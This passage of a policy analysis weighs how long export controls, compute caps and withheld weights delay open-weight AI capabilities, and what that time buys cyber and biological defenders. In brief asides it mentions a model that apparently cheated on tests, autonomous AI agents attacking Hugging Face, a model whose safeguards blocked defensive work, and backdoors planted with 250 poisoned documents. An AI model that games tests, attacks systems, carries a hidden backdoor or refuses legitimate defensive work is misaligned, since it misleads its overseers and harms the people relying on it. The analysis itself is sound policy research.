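The Diffusion Framework combined weight controls with chip controls. In the leaked draft, approved companies could build computing clusters in most countries, but only about as large as the largest clusters of 12 months earlier. Such a rule delays a capability by less than 12 months, because methods improve while the permitted clusters grow. If each year the largest training runs grow fivefold and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls sixfold, the formula gives a delay of just under six months.

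American controls on chip exports to China have been a partial test of the approach since 2022. The think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) argues that good controls on chips, memory and networking equipment "delay and degrade" China's ability to train frontier models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but says they didn't stop DeepSeek from releasing competitive open-weight models. An article in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying rivals access keeps the United States ahead.

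Chip controls can delay Chinese developers by months without deciding who leads. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, while the largest anywhere have probably passed 10²⁶, a gap of at least fivefold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a developer on a fixed compute budget would close a fivefold gap in about 11 months. Open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, trailed the frontier by about six months in early 2026. The chip shortage has probably slowed Chinese developers, but growing budgets, copied methods and distillation have partly offset it.

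The evidence from China is also weaker because companies there can rent chips abroad that they aren't allowed to import. The Commerce Department addressed this remote access in an interim rule of 16 November, which CNAS examines in *Unpacking the Remote Access Rule*. If the rule works, the open-weight lag should grow over the following year.

MIRI's proposed international agreement, published in November 2025, goes much further. The United States and China would lead a coalition that caps training runs at 10²⁴ operations, tracks AI chips to enforce the cap and prohibits research that brings superintelligence closer. The agreement is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, and would delay open access as a side effect. Because it restricts research, the assumption that methods stay public would no longer hold.

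If a closed model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train before the cap took effect, a replicator allowed 10²⁴ operations can use only 1/500 as much compute, and its limit won't rise.

| Limits in force | Fall in compute needed | Wait for a from-scratch replica |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the budget grows 3.75-fold a year | Sixfold a year | 2.0 years |
| Cap on training runs | Sixfold a year | 3.5 years |
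| Cap, with weak limits on research | Threefold a year | 5.7 years |
| Cap, with strong limits on research | Twofold a year | 9.0 years |

The yearly falls of threefold and twofold are guesses at what a ban on publishing or conducting research might achieve. Without any agreement, a well-funded open developer would have matched the model after about six months, so the public wouldn't have had to wait for a replica. Subtracting those six months leaves a delay of three to eight and a half years.

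Existing open weights are the main reason that estimate could be too high. A developer could improve Kimi K3.1 Pro through post-training alone, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2, and would start much closer to the frontier than someone training from scratch. The agreement would also have to detect or limit post-training, which is harder because post-training takes fewer chips. A delay of years is therefore plausible only for capabilities well beyond those of the open models that exist when the agreement starts.

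A fixed cap also becomes less effective as methods improve, unless the parties keep lowering it. Limits on research would slow that improvement, but they are the hardest part of an agreement to enforce, because a few people can develop an idea in private with little computing power. In the United States, they would also raise a more serious free-speech problem than limits on weights, because papers are plainly speech.

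If the limits held, they would be the only restrictions considered here that prevent developers in every country from replacing the withheld weights. They would also restrict a lot of harmless research and computing, so they are hard to justify if their only purpose is to delay open weights.

The table compares the restrictions. A dagger marks figures calculated from release dates or the compute formula, which no source reports.

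| Restriction | Remaining route to an open equal | Estimated delay | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai postpones GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's own later release | Two weeks for cyber capability, almost none for general capability† | A one-point difference in general score doesn't matter |
| Moonshot withholds Kimi K3 for good | GLM-5.3 | 32 days† | Z.ai would have published on the same day |
| US Diffusion Framework | Any published weights | None† | The covered weights would not have leaked or become public anyway |
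| US bans American developers from publishing weights | Chinese developers | None at the open frontier; 91 to 165 days for fully open models† | K2 Horizon equals Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| US bans the hosting of Chinese weights | Hosts in other countries | None for determined users† | Foreign copies stay easy to find |
| China adopts its draft with automatic licences | Chinese developers, after filing | A few days† | The ministry approves every filing |
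| China refuses licences above two trillion parameters | Smaller Chinese models | 32 days for Kimi K3's level† | The ministry ignores the top-ten condition |
| China refuses licences to all leading models | American and European developers | About four months, probably growing† | American developers keep their pace without new Chinese weights |
| The US and China both stop publication | Developers in France, Abu Dhabi, Switzerland and elsewhere | Seven to 18 months† | Remaining developers don't gain much more compute or staff |
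| Both countries also cap training and restrict research | Replicas below the cap, and further training of published weights | Three to eight and a half years† | Post-training of existing open models can't close the gap |

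## Whether the delay is long enough to prepare against misuse

Postponing a release only changes when anyone can download a dangerous capability. The main argument for delay is that defenders can use the time to make the capability less harmful. In 2026 they had nearly five months between the first closed model that could build advanced software attacks by itself and an open-weight model that could do much the same. That was long enough to fix many flaws in well-maintained software, but too short for many organisations to install the fixes. Biological defences take much longer to prepare.

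### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's appearance in frontier models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She was answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors indefinitely. A given level of capability gets cheaper to reach every year, so Toner thinks such a regime would have to monitor more and more people and would still fail. She does support limited delays, which lengthen the buffer, and sees forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier as the other way to lengthen it.

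Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had made a similar case a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability without changing which AI systems exist or who has them. They describe harm as a chain of events: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Withholding weights slows the spread, while adaptation addresses the later steps. If terrorists planned to use AI to attack a power grid, for example, better intrusion detection might deter them, patched software might stop the attack, and backup generators could keep hospitals running if it succeeded. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release frontier systems in stages to give society more time for such measures.

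For this to work, someone has to see the capability coming, someone has to act on the warning, and the defence has to be ready before the capability is public:

time to start + time to finish ≤ advance warning + lag.

Advance warning is the time between a reliable forecast of the capability and the first closed model that has it. Toner measures her buffer from the forecast, so it can be longer than the preparation window, which starts when that model appears. Withholding weights helps by lengthening the lag.

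Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. She expects trouble if several threats arrive at once, or if someone finds a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 came close to the second case, because Z.ai built it by further training GLM-5.2's base model, which anyone could already download.

### The head start from Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, describe it in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* as the first model that could build sophisticated software attacks from beginning to end on its own. Anthropic expected other developers' models to gain the same ability, so it gave access only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

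The warning was very clear. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* confirmed a step up over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI reported that sceptics doubted the model deserved special treatment, because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. GPT-5.5 came out only 16 days after the announcement, so defenders had little time before another closed model offered similar abilities, though OpenAI could still monitor and block its users.

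Defenders acted quickly too. On 22 May, 45 days after the announcement, Anthropic reported that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched* puts the number of partners at roughly 50. Epoch AI describes the programme as a $100+ million initiative.

The 10,000 figure counts flaws that partners found, many of which may have stayed unfixed for some time. Repairs are better documented at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. According to Anthropic, its earlier model Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in February, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found in the first round of testing, according to a Mozilla statement quoted in Schneier (2026), *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*.

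CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla made 423 security fixes in April, compared with roughly 420 over the previous 14 months. That is about 14 times the previous monthly average. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the improvement partly to better techniques for steering models and filtering their output, so the model itself explains only part of the increase.

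Mozilla concluded in *The zero-days are numbered* that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively", but the evidence from November is less encouraging. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Cyber model found 81 more vulnerabilities in Firefox, all of which Mozilla classed as critical. Mozilla's engineers had already searched the same code with several generations of frontier models. Some of the 81 may be too difficult for today's open models to find, which would keep users safe from them for a while. But even a well-defended product evidently still had serious flaws seven months after Mythos Preview appeared.

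Firefox is also a favourable case because Mozilla has a full-time security team, was working with Anthropic before the announcement and can send updates straight to its users. Bernardi and colleagues list three things that stop well-informed people from adapting: a lack of shared awareness, institutions without the money or skill to respond, and poor coordination between countries. A small water company that runs old software could easily face all three.

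### Whether open models have reached its level

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript software, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Such a small difference could easily be chance. Anthropic ran these tests and has a commercial interest in portraying an open rival as dangerous, but the result isn't flattering to its own model.

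Broader tests are less clear. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a lag of six to seven months. Counting back from the release of the weights gives January or February, before Mythos Preview, but counting back from the article's publication in October gives roughly the time of the announcement.

The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, each with many dependent steps. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen the same progress in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so defenders had at least eight months' warning of this kind of ability.

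In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. Irregular found that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, which makes the model look better at finding unfamiliar flaws than it is. Closed models also use remembered code, so this doesn't necessarily distort their comparison with GLM-5.3.

GLM-5.3 has therefore probably reached Mythos Preview's level at building attacks on known flaws, though its ability to carry out long attacks on a whole network is less certain. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be even stronger. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that it outperformed its predecessor on Moonshot's own cyber test, even though Moonshot had removed cyber data from its training.

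Only part of the 143 days can count as delay, because Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its leading models anyway. Restricting access may have lengthened the wait by limiting distillation.

### From a fix to an installed patch

The four to seven months that AISI measured seem ample compared with the time organisations take to install a patch. The median time to patch critical flaws was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to Verizon figures in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026).

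Before organisations can install a fix, someone has to find the flaw, and the software's maker has to write and ship the fix. Researchers customarily give the maker up to 90 days to do so, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. If the maker takes all 90 days and customers take the median 43 to install the fix, half the affected organisations will have it 133 days after the flaw is reported.

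On that schedule, a flaw that a Glasswing partner reported on 7 April would have had a fix by 6 July, and half of all organisations would have installed it by 18 August, ten days before GLM-5.3's weights came out. For a flaw reported on 22 May, half would have installed the fix by 2 October, five weeks after the release. Mozilla was much faster than this, but many makers of industrial and medical equipment probably are not.

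Organisations are slow to patch because they need to test patches to avoid crashes, and many patches require temporary shutdowns, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Attackers already benefit, since most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victim hasn't patched. In one case, an attacker took nine hours after a flaw became public to build a working attack and aim it at government targets, and better models let more people work that fast.

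A simple calculation shows how much extra delay can help. Suppose that, once a fix is out, half of the remaining organisations install it every 43 days. After *t* days, the share still exposed is

2^(−*t*/43).

A two-week postponement like Z.ai's would give 20% of organisations time to install a new fix. The 32 days that withholding Kimi K3 might have gained would be enough for 40%, and four months would be enough for 86%. The benefit is smaller for older fixes. About 10% of organisations would still be exposed 143 days after a fix is released, and two more weeks would reduce that to 8%. The share still exposed is probably larger than these figures, because some organisations never install the fix.

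### When the fix itself helps attackers

Fixing a flaw can also reveal it. Open-source developers often publish the corrected code before they deliver the update, and an attacker can study the correction to learn what was wrong. The time between publishing the code and delivering the update is called the patch gap.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this gap. The model produced working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, each in less than two days and with about $1,000 of computing. The researchers spent around $100,000 on similar attempts against Chrome, all of which failed.

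The $1,000 figure understates what an attacker would need to start from nothing. Ament and colleagues are experienced researchers, and they spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preparation and early experiments. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall. Still, neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work, which the researchers had described as a security exercise.

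A longer wait for open weights doesn't close the patch gap, because every published fix opens a new one. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but an attack took only two days. Ament and colleagues advise developers to ship fixes sooner and keep them private until they are ready to ship.

A longer delay could give developers time to change how they work, if they use it. Anthropic warned them in June with a study, described on its Frontier Red Team page, in which Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla explained on 29 October how it would space out certain fixes to give attackers fewer clues at once. That was nearly five months after the warning and two months after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Mozilla had taken other precautions in the meantime,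 but the sequence suggests that even a capable organisation may not finish adapting until an open model has made the problem concrete.

### Biology and the help novices get

Biological defences take longer because they depend on factories, laboratories and regulation. Toner's list includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad vaccines and antiviral drugs, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She offers the list as a sketch, since she isn't a biosecurity expert, and doesn't say how long each measure would take.

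Past experience suggests that these measures take years to put in place. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. That was faster than for any previous vaccine against a new disease, and it relied on many years of earlier research. Developers can't start on a vaccine for a specific pathogen until they know what the pathogen is, so a delay is mainly useful for building factories and developing vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. Governments would probably need years to buy stockpiles for entire populations, and would have to replace them as they expired.

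DNA screening needs less new science, but it has moved slowly too. President Biden called for screening rules in an executive order in October 2023. In May 2025, about 18 months later, the Trump administration ordered officials to revise or replace the resulting framework. A four-month delay in releasing a model's weights would have covered less than a quarter of that time.

Advance warning may be longer in biology. Toner quotes OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She concluded in 2025 that the adaptation buffer for that capability had already begun. If she was right, that buffer may be over by now, because open models have since passed the general capability of the closed models of early 2025. General capability is an imperfect guide to biological skill, though.

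The evidence that models help novices this much is weak. In the one randomised trial of novices doing laboratory work, published in 2026, access to AI models brought no significant benefit on the main endpoint. This trial is better evidence than a test of a model's knowledge, because a novice can have correct instructions and still lack the manual skill to follow them. But few participants in either group completed the main task, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, and there appears to be no comparable trial of 2026 models.

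A model's safeguards offer limited protection while defenders prepare. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, even with its safeguards intact, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in the comparison.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that AI lacks. A biological attacker also needs physical materials, which gives defenders one advantage. If suppliers screen orders for dangerous DNA, that screening still protects against attacks after the weights are public.

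### When the capability reaches cheap hardware

Defenders get some more time against attackers who can't afford to run a large model. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card take up to a year to match the frontier, while Toner had assumed a couple of years.

If the one-year figure holds for cyber skills, a model as capable as Mythos Preview will run on a home computer by about April 2027, roughly seven months after GLM-5.3's weights came out. It may take longer, because Epoch AI's finding is about general performance and smaller models tend to do worse on long, difficult tasks.

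*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai has already released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as the full model. The software developer jyn writes in *a year to fix security* that almost anyone with some savings could run Flash day and night. They would need to buy or rent expensive equipment, because even compressed to half a byte per parameter, Flash takes up 160 gigabytes, several times the memory of a consumer graphics card.

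Paying to use a model is much cheaper than owning the hardware to run it. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers used Flash to build an attack from previously disclosed flaws for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. Experts supervised it, so this is weak evidence of what a novice could do. In AISI's tests, an attempt at an entire simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. The simulated networks lack the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected company, so a real attack would probably take more attempts.

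An attacker with $1,000 therefore doesn't have to wait for a model that runs at home. But renting leaves payment records, and the hosting company can cut a customer off. Those controls disappear once the attacker can run the model on a private machine, so the extra months matter most for police and hosting companies.

### Time needed and time available

The table compares defences with the time defenders had, or could expect, to prepare them. The software rows use the 143 days between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, and the vaccine row uses the six months by which open models typically trailed closed ones in early 2026.

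| Defence | Time needed | Time available | Ready in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a well-maintained browser | Weeks for the first 271 flaws | 143 days | Largely, but 81 critical flaws turned up later |
| Getting a fix installed by half of organisations | 133 days from the report, if the maker takes 90 | 143 days for a flaw reported on 7 April, 98 for one reported on 22 May | Only for the earliest reports |
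| Delivering a browser fix before an attacker can use it | Up to a week with weekly updates | Less than two days | No |
| Producing a vaccine against a new pathogen | 11 months at record speed | About six months, plus any advance warning | Only with at least five months' warning and an identified pathogen |

Extra delay would help most with installing patches. Another five weeks would have given half of organisations time to install the fix for flaws reported on 22 May before GLM-5.3 became public. Adding the four months that China might gain by refusing licences to its leading developers would have given them time even for a flaw reported in mid-August.

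Adding those four months to the usual six would still give defenders a month less than the record time for developing a Covid-19 vaccine. A delay of 18 months, the upper estimate for a joint American and Chinese restriction, would be long enough to build some manufacturing capacity if governments paid for it at the start. DNA screening depends less on when the weights are released, because a supplier can refuse a dangerous order whichever model the customer has used.

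## What the delay is worth to rival developers and states, and what it costs

Companies and governments that compete in AI value a delay for the lead it preserves. How much capability a lead of a few months represents depends on how fast models improve. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, a rival four months behind can manage tasks only half as long. In general, the leader's tasks are longer by a factor of

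2^(lag / doubling time).

| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 days, the delay from withholding Kimi K3 | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |

The argument that a lag of a few months matters more as progress speeds up assumes that the lag stays the same in months, but it could shrink. If the leader and its rivals both start working twice as fast, a six-month lag shrinks to three months and the gap in capability stays the same. The gap widens only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals.

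Longer tasks also matter more to some users than to others. Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, and Axios argued that many companies and governments might prefer a cheaper model near the frontier that they could run themselves. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to boost many sectors of the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. A government with that economic aim can tolerate being a few months behind, but it loses much more if its companies are slow to adopt the models. In a direct contest, such as one side's hackers against another's defences, a few months could matter a great deal.

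### If AI speeds up AI research

The leading laboratory could pull further ahead by using its best model to build the next one. Suppose open developers are six months behind and keep their usual pace, while the leader doubles its own. After six months, the leader would be ahead by a year's progress at the old pace. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, at the recent rate of 14 points a year, the gap would grow from seven points to 14.

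If the leader sped up, the measured lag would not grow at first. Six months later, open models would reach the level the leader had when it sped up, so the lag would still be six months. It would take a full year from the speed-up for the lag to reach nine months. The gap in points would be an earlier sign of the change.

Much of the evidence for an acceleration comes from laboratories' own reports of how much of their code and research their models produce. These figures are hard for outsiders to check, and they measure work done rather than progress. Suppose a laboratory spends half its development time on human work and half waiting for experiments and training runs. If AI makes the human work ten times faster, development still takes 55% as long, so it is only about 1.8 times faster overall.

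The waiting is a serious constraint, because developers still need large experiments to test their methods, and better research assistants don't supply more chips.

If AI progress were accelerating in a self-sustaining way, with each model shortening the work on the next by more than the last one did, capability scores should climb ever more steeply. There is no clear sign of that yet. Epoch AI describes the rise since September 2024 with a single yearly rate, although an average over two years could hide a recent change. But a leader could pull away without self-sustaining acceleration. A one-off 1.8-fold speed-up would have nearly the same effect as the doubling in the example, provided that rivals didn't get the same help.

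Better evidence may come from regulation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a frontier AI bill to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Audited figures would be more useful if they included how long it took to achieve a given improvement from one model to the next, as well as the share of the work AI did.

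### Rivals with and without their own models

A rival that trains its own models gains a great deal if the leader publishes its weights, because a laboratory six months behind could download the leader's model and start its next project from there. If the leader withholds the weights, the rival cannot do this, but it still has its own model and researchers and whatever it can learn from the leader's papers and paid service.

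It makes little difference to the leader whether such a rival publishes its own weights. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says his main worry is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. He points out that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army. A rule against publishing would not stop that model. Amodei wants tighter chip controls, which limit what a rival can train whether or not it publishes.

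Countries and companies that can't train a frontier model depend on what others release. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it launched in March 2026, turned out to use DeepSeek V3 as its base, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Alibaba's Qwen. If China stopped releasing weights, developers like these could keep the ones they have but would have to wait for another country's release to get a better base. Buying access to a closed model would fill some of the gap, but the supplier could cut them off.

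Cursor, the American coding platform, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In August 2026 SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought the company, and Cursor has since told Congress that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Phasing them out is much easier for a company whose owner has its own frontier models, an alternative most start-ups lack.

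### What anyone would have to do with the time

A lead has no value to the public if the leader and its government do nothing differently because of it. The US government's record gives some reason to expect that. A House committee warned in 2012 that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Years later, Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recounts in a joint report with the House's select committee on China.

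The two committees were quicker this time. They began investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and reported on 20 November. But by then GLM-5.3, which roughly equals Mythos Preview at building software attacks, had been public for nearly three months. Setting up chip controls and a national testing system would take longer than writing a report.

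Amodei proposes that a government stop chip smuggling, deter large-scale distillation and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He accepts that the tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree to them. Six months might be enough to design a test and try it on a few models, but it is very unlikely to be enough to negotiate an agreement from nothing. A delay therefore helps most if governments have already done the slow work and need only a few more months to finish.

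A laboratory six months ahead of open models could in principle slow down and spend that time on safety research without an open model overtaking it. But its closed competitors are much closer. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so either company would have fallen behind the other if it had paused alone for a few months.

Using the time this way therefore requires coordination. Willison reports that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, addressed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* to the American government on 28 July. The number of signatories suggests that they don't expect their employers to manage that coordination alone.

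### Defenders and researchers lose tools

The best-known example of an open-weight model helping defenders is Hugging Face's response to an attack by autonomous OpenAI agents in July 2026. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's safeguards failed to identify their work as defensive. They switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and contained the attack "very quickly", Hugging Face's Yacine Jernite told CNBC, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

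GLM-5.2 was only a few weeks old. If Z.ai had held it back for three months, Hugging Face would have had to use an older open model such as Kimi K2.6. That might have been good enough, so the episode is better evidence for the value of having some capable open model than for the value of having the newest one. Hugging Face's business also depends on sharing open models, so it has an interest in telling the story.

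A closed developer can meet some of this need by approving defenders for a less restricted model, as Anthropic does in Project Glasswing. But an organisation that applies during an attack may have to wait for approval, and it may not want to send evidence of the break-in to another company's servers.

GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face partly because it seldom refuses requests, which also makes it useful to attackers. When the non-profit SaferAI gave it offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks, it refused none, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in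 a week the way a ransomware gang can.

Open weights have reportedly helped an attacker too. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. One success on each side isn't enough to show whether open weights help attackers or defenders more. But defenders can partly replace open weights with approved access to closed models, which attackers can't rely on getting.

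Withholding weights also hampers some outside safety research. Anyone can pay for access to a closed model and test how it responds to harmful requests. Researchers could, for example, run a test like CAISI's from 2025, which found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used common jailbreaking techniques, compared with 8% for American models. But researchers need the weights to study what happens inside a model or to measure how easily further training removes its safeguards. Older and smaller models can be used for some of this work, but not for studying skills that only the newest models have.

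If a developer publishes a model's exact training data, outsiders can search it for malicious documents, which they can't do with the weights alone. Anthropic and AISI found that as few as 250 such documents can give a language model a hidden backdoor, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Without the weights, however, outsiders can't examine the finished model directly to see whether a suspicious document had any effect.

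### Fewer suppliers, and more of them Chinese

The July letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology in the hands of a few suppliers (printed in full in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI*, 2026). A separate letter from over 200 start-ups warns that restrictions could create a monopoly among AI giants, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

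Open weights limit what closed developers can charge. Anyone with servers can sell access to a published model, and competition among sellers pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The House committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, though Opus 4.8 cost only about 1.7 times as much as Kimi K3. Withholding the newest open model for a month would do customers little harm, because they could keep using the previous one. If every developer stopped publishing, the harm would grow as the existing models aged.

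The letter's signatories have interests of their own. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and many of the smaller signatories build on open weights. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) notes that the letter doesn't mention China, although Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models. Much of the benefit the letter describes therefore comes from Chinese models today.

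American companies already use those models heavily. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American requests on OpenRouter in August, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* (Rogin and Frankel) reports that Chinese models' share of tokens among all OpenRouter users nearly tripled between January and the summer, to almost 60%. These figures omit companies that run the models on their own servers, which understates Chinese models' share, and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which overstates it.

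The House committees blame this partly on the lack of an American open-weight model with competitive price and performance. If so, the decisions of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to withhold their best weights have a drawback that can outlast the delay. A company that adapts a Chinese model while waiting for an American one may not switch later, since replacing a model built into its products can take months.

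The harm from this dependence is less clear. The committees warn that Chinese models may carry risks that ordinary tests miss. Uren calls this "a bit handwavy" because the same is true of any AI system, and he worries more that American developers will lose the market. The committees' argument about supply is stronger. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and China's draft export rules could restrict future releases. Neither affects weights that a company has already downloaded under a permissive licence, but either could leave the company without a newer model to replace them.

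Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, says the committees' report makes 12 recommendations. One would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Another would start a national programme for American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared testing and federal agencies as customers. The programme would also give developers lawful access to American frontier models for training, which is in effect licensed distillation. Uren supports the programme but expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby hard against this access.

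### Anthropic's position

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign the July letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Google and OpenAI, which also sell closed models, signed shortly after the first companies.

In his reply, Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agrees that they widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where an attacker might act quickly but a defence takes years. He wants each model tested before release to settle the question.

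Critics see a commercial motive in Anthropic's position. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, wrote that who didn't sign the letter was "far more interesting than who did", and The Next Web quotes another critic who says open weights compete with Anthropic's business strategy. Anthropic stands to gain from a crackdown on distillation. But a ban on American companies using Chinese models would probably help it more, and Amodei opposes such a ban, arguing that it wouldn't stop attackers because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

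Amodei's position is closer to a ban for the strongest models. If a model fails a mandatory test because it can be used to build biological weapons, a closed developer might still sell it with monitoring and safeguards. An open developer couldn't do the same, because users can remove the safeguards, so failing the test would in practice mean withholding the weights. Amodei mentions new training methods that might make open models safer, and the outcome would depend on how well they work.

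### Releasing weights on a schedule

Leading laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, proposes requiring those that use the exemption to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations.

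A schedule would turn indefinite withholding into a delay of known length, which would help defenders and companies plan. Choosing the length is the hard part. Chinese models usually lag American closed releases by about six months. If American laboratories published each model nine months after its closed release, Chinese models would be about three months ahead of the published American ones, and few users would switch to the American models.

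Releasing American weights after three months would make them public about three months before comparable Chinese ones, but it would also halve the time defenders have before an equally capable model is public. Chinese laboratories could download the weights too, which could shrink their lag from six months to three. American laboratories would then lose part of the lead that withholding was meant to protect.

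The Manhattan Institute accepts that the models must be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the owners' intellectual property, and it says few models would meet all three conditions. More could qualify if developers published versions without dangerous skills. Moonshot tried to make such a version by removing cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. An American version that was three months behind the frontier at office work and programming, but much weaker at building cyberattacks, could win customers without shortening the time defenders have. It would still give Chinese laboratories a better base model, and they could try to train the missing skills back in.
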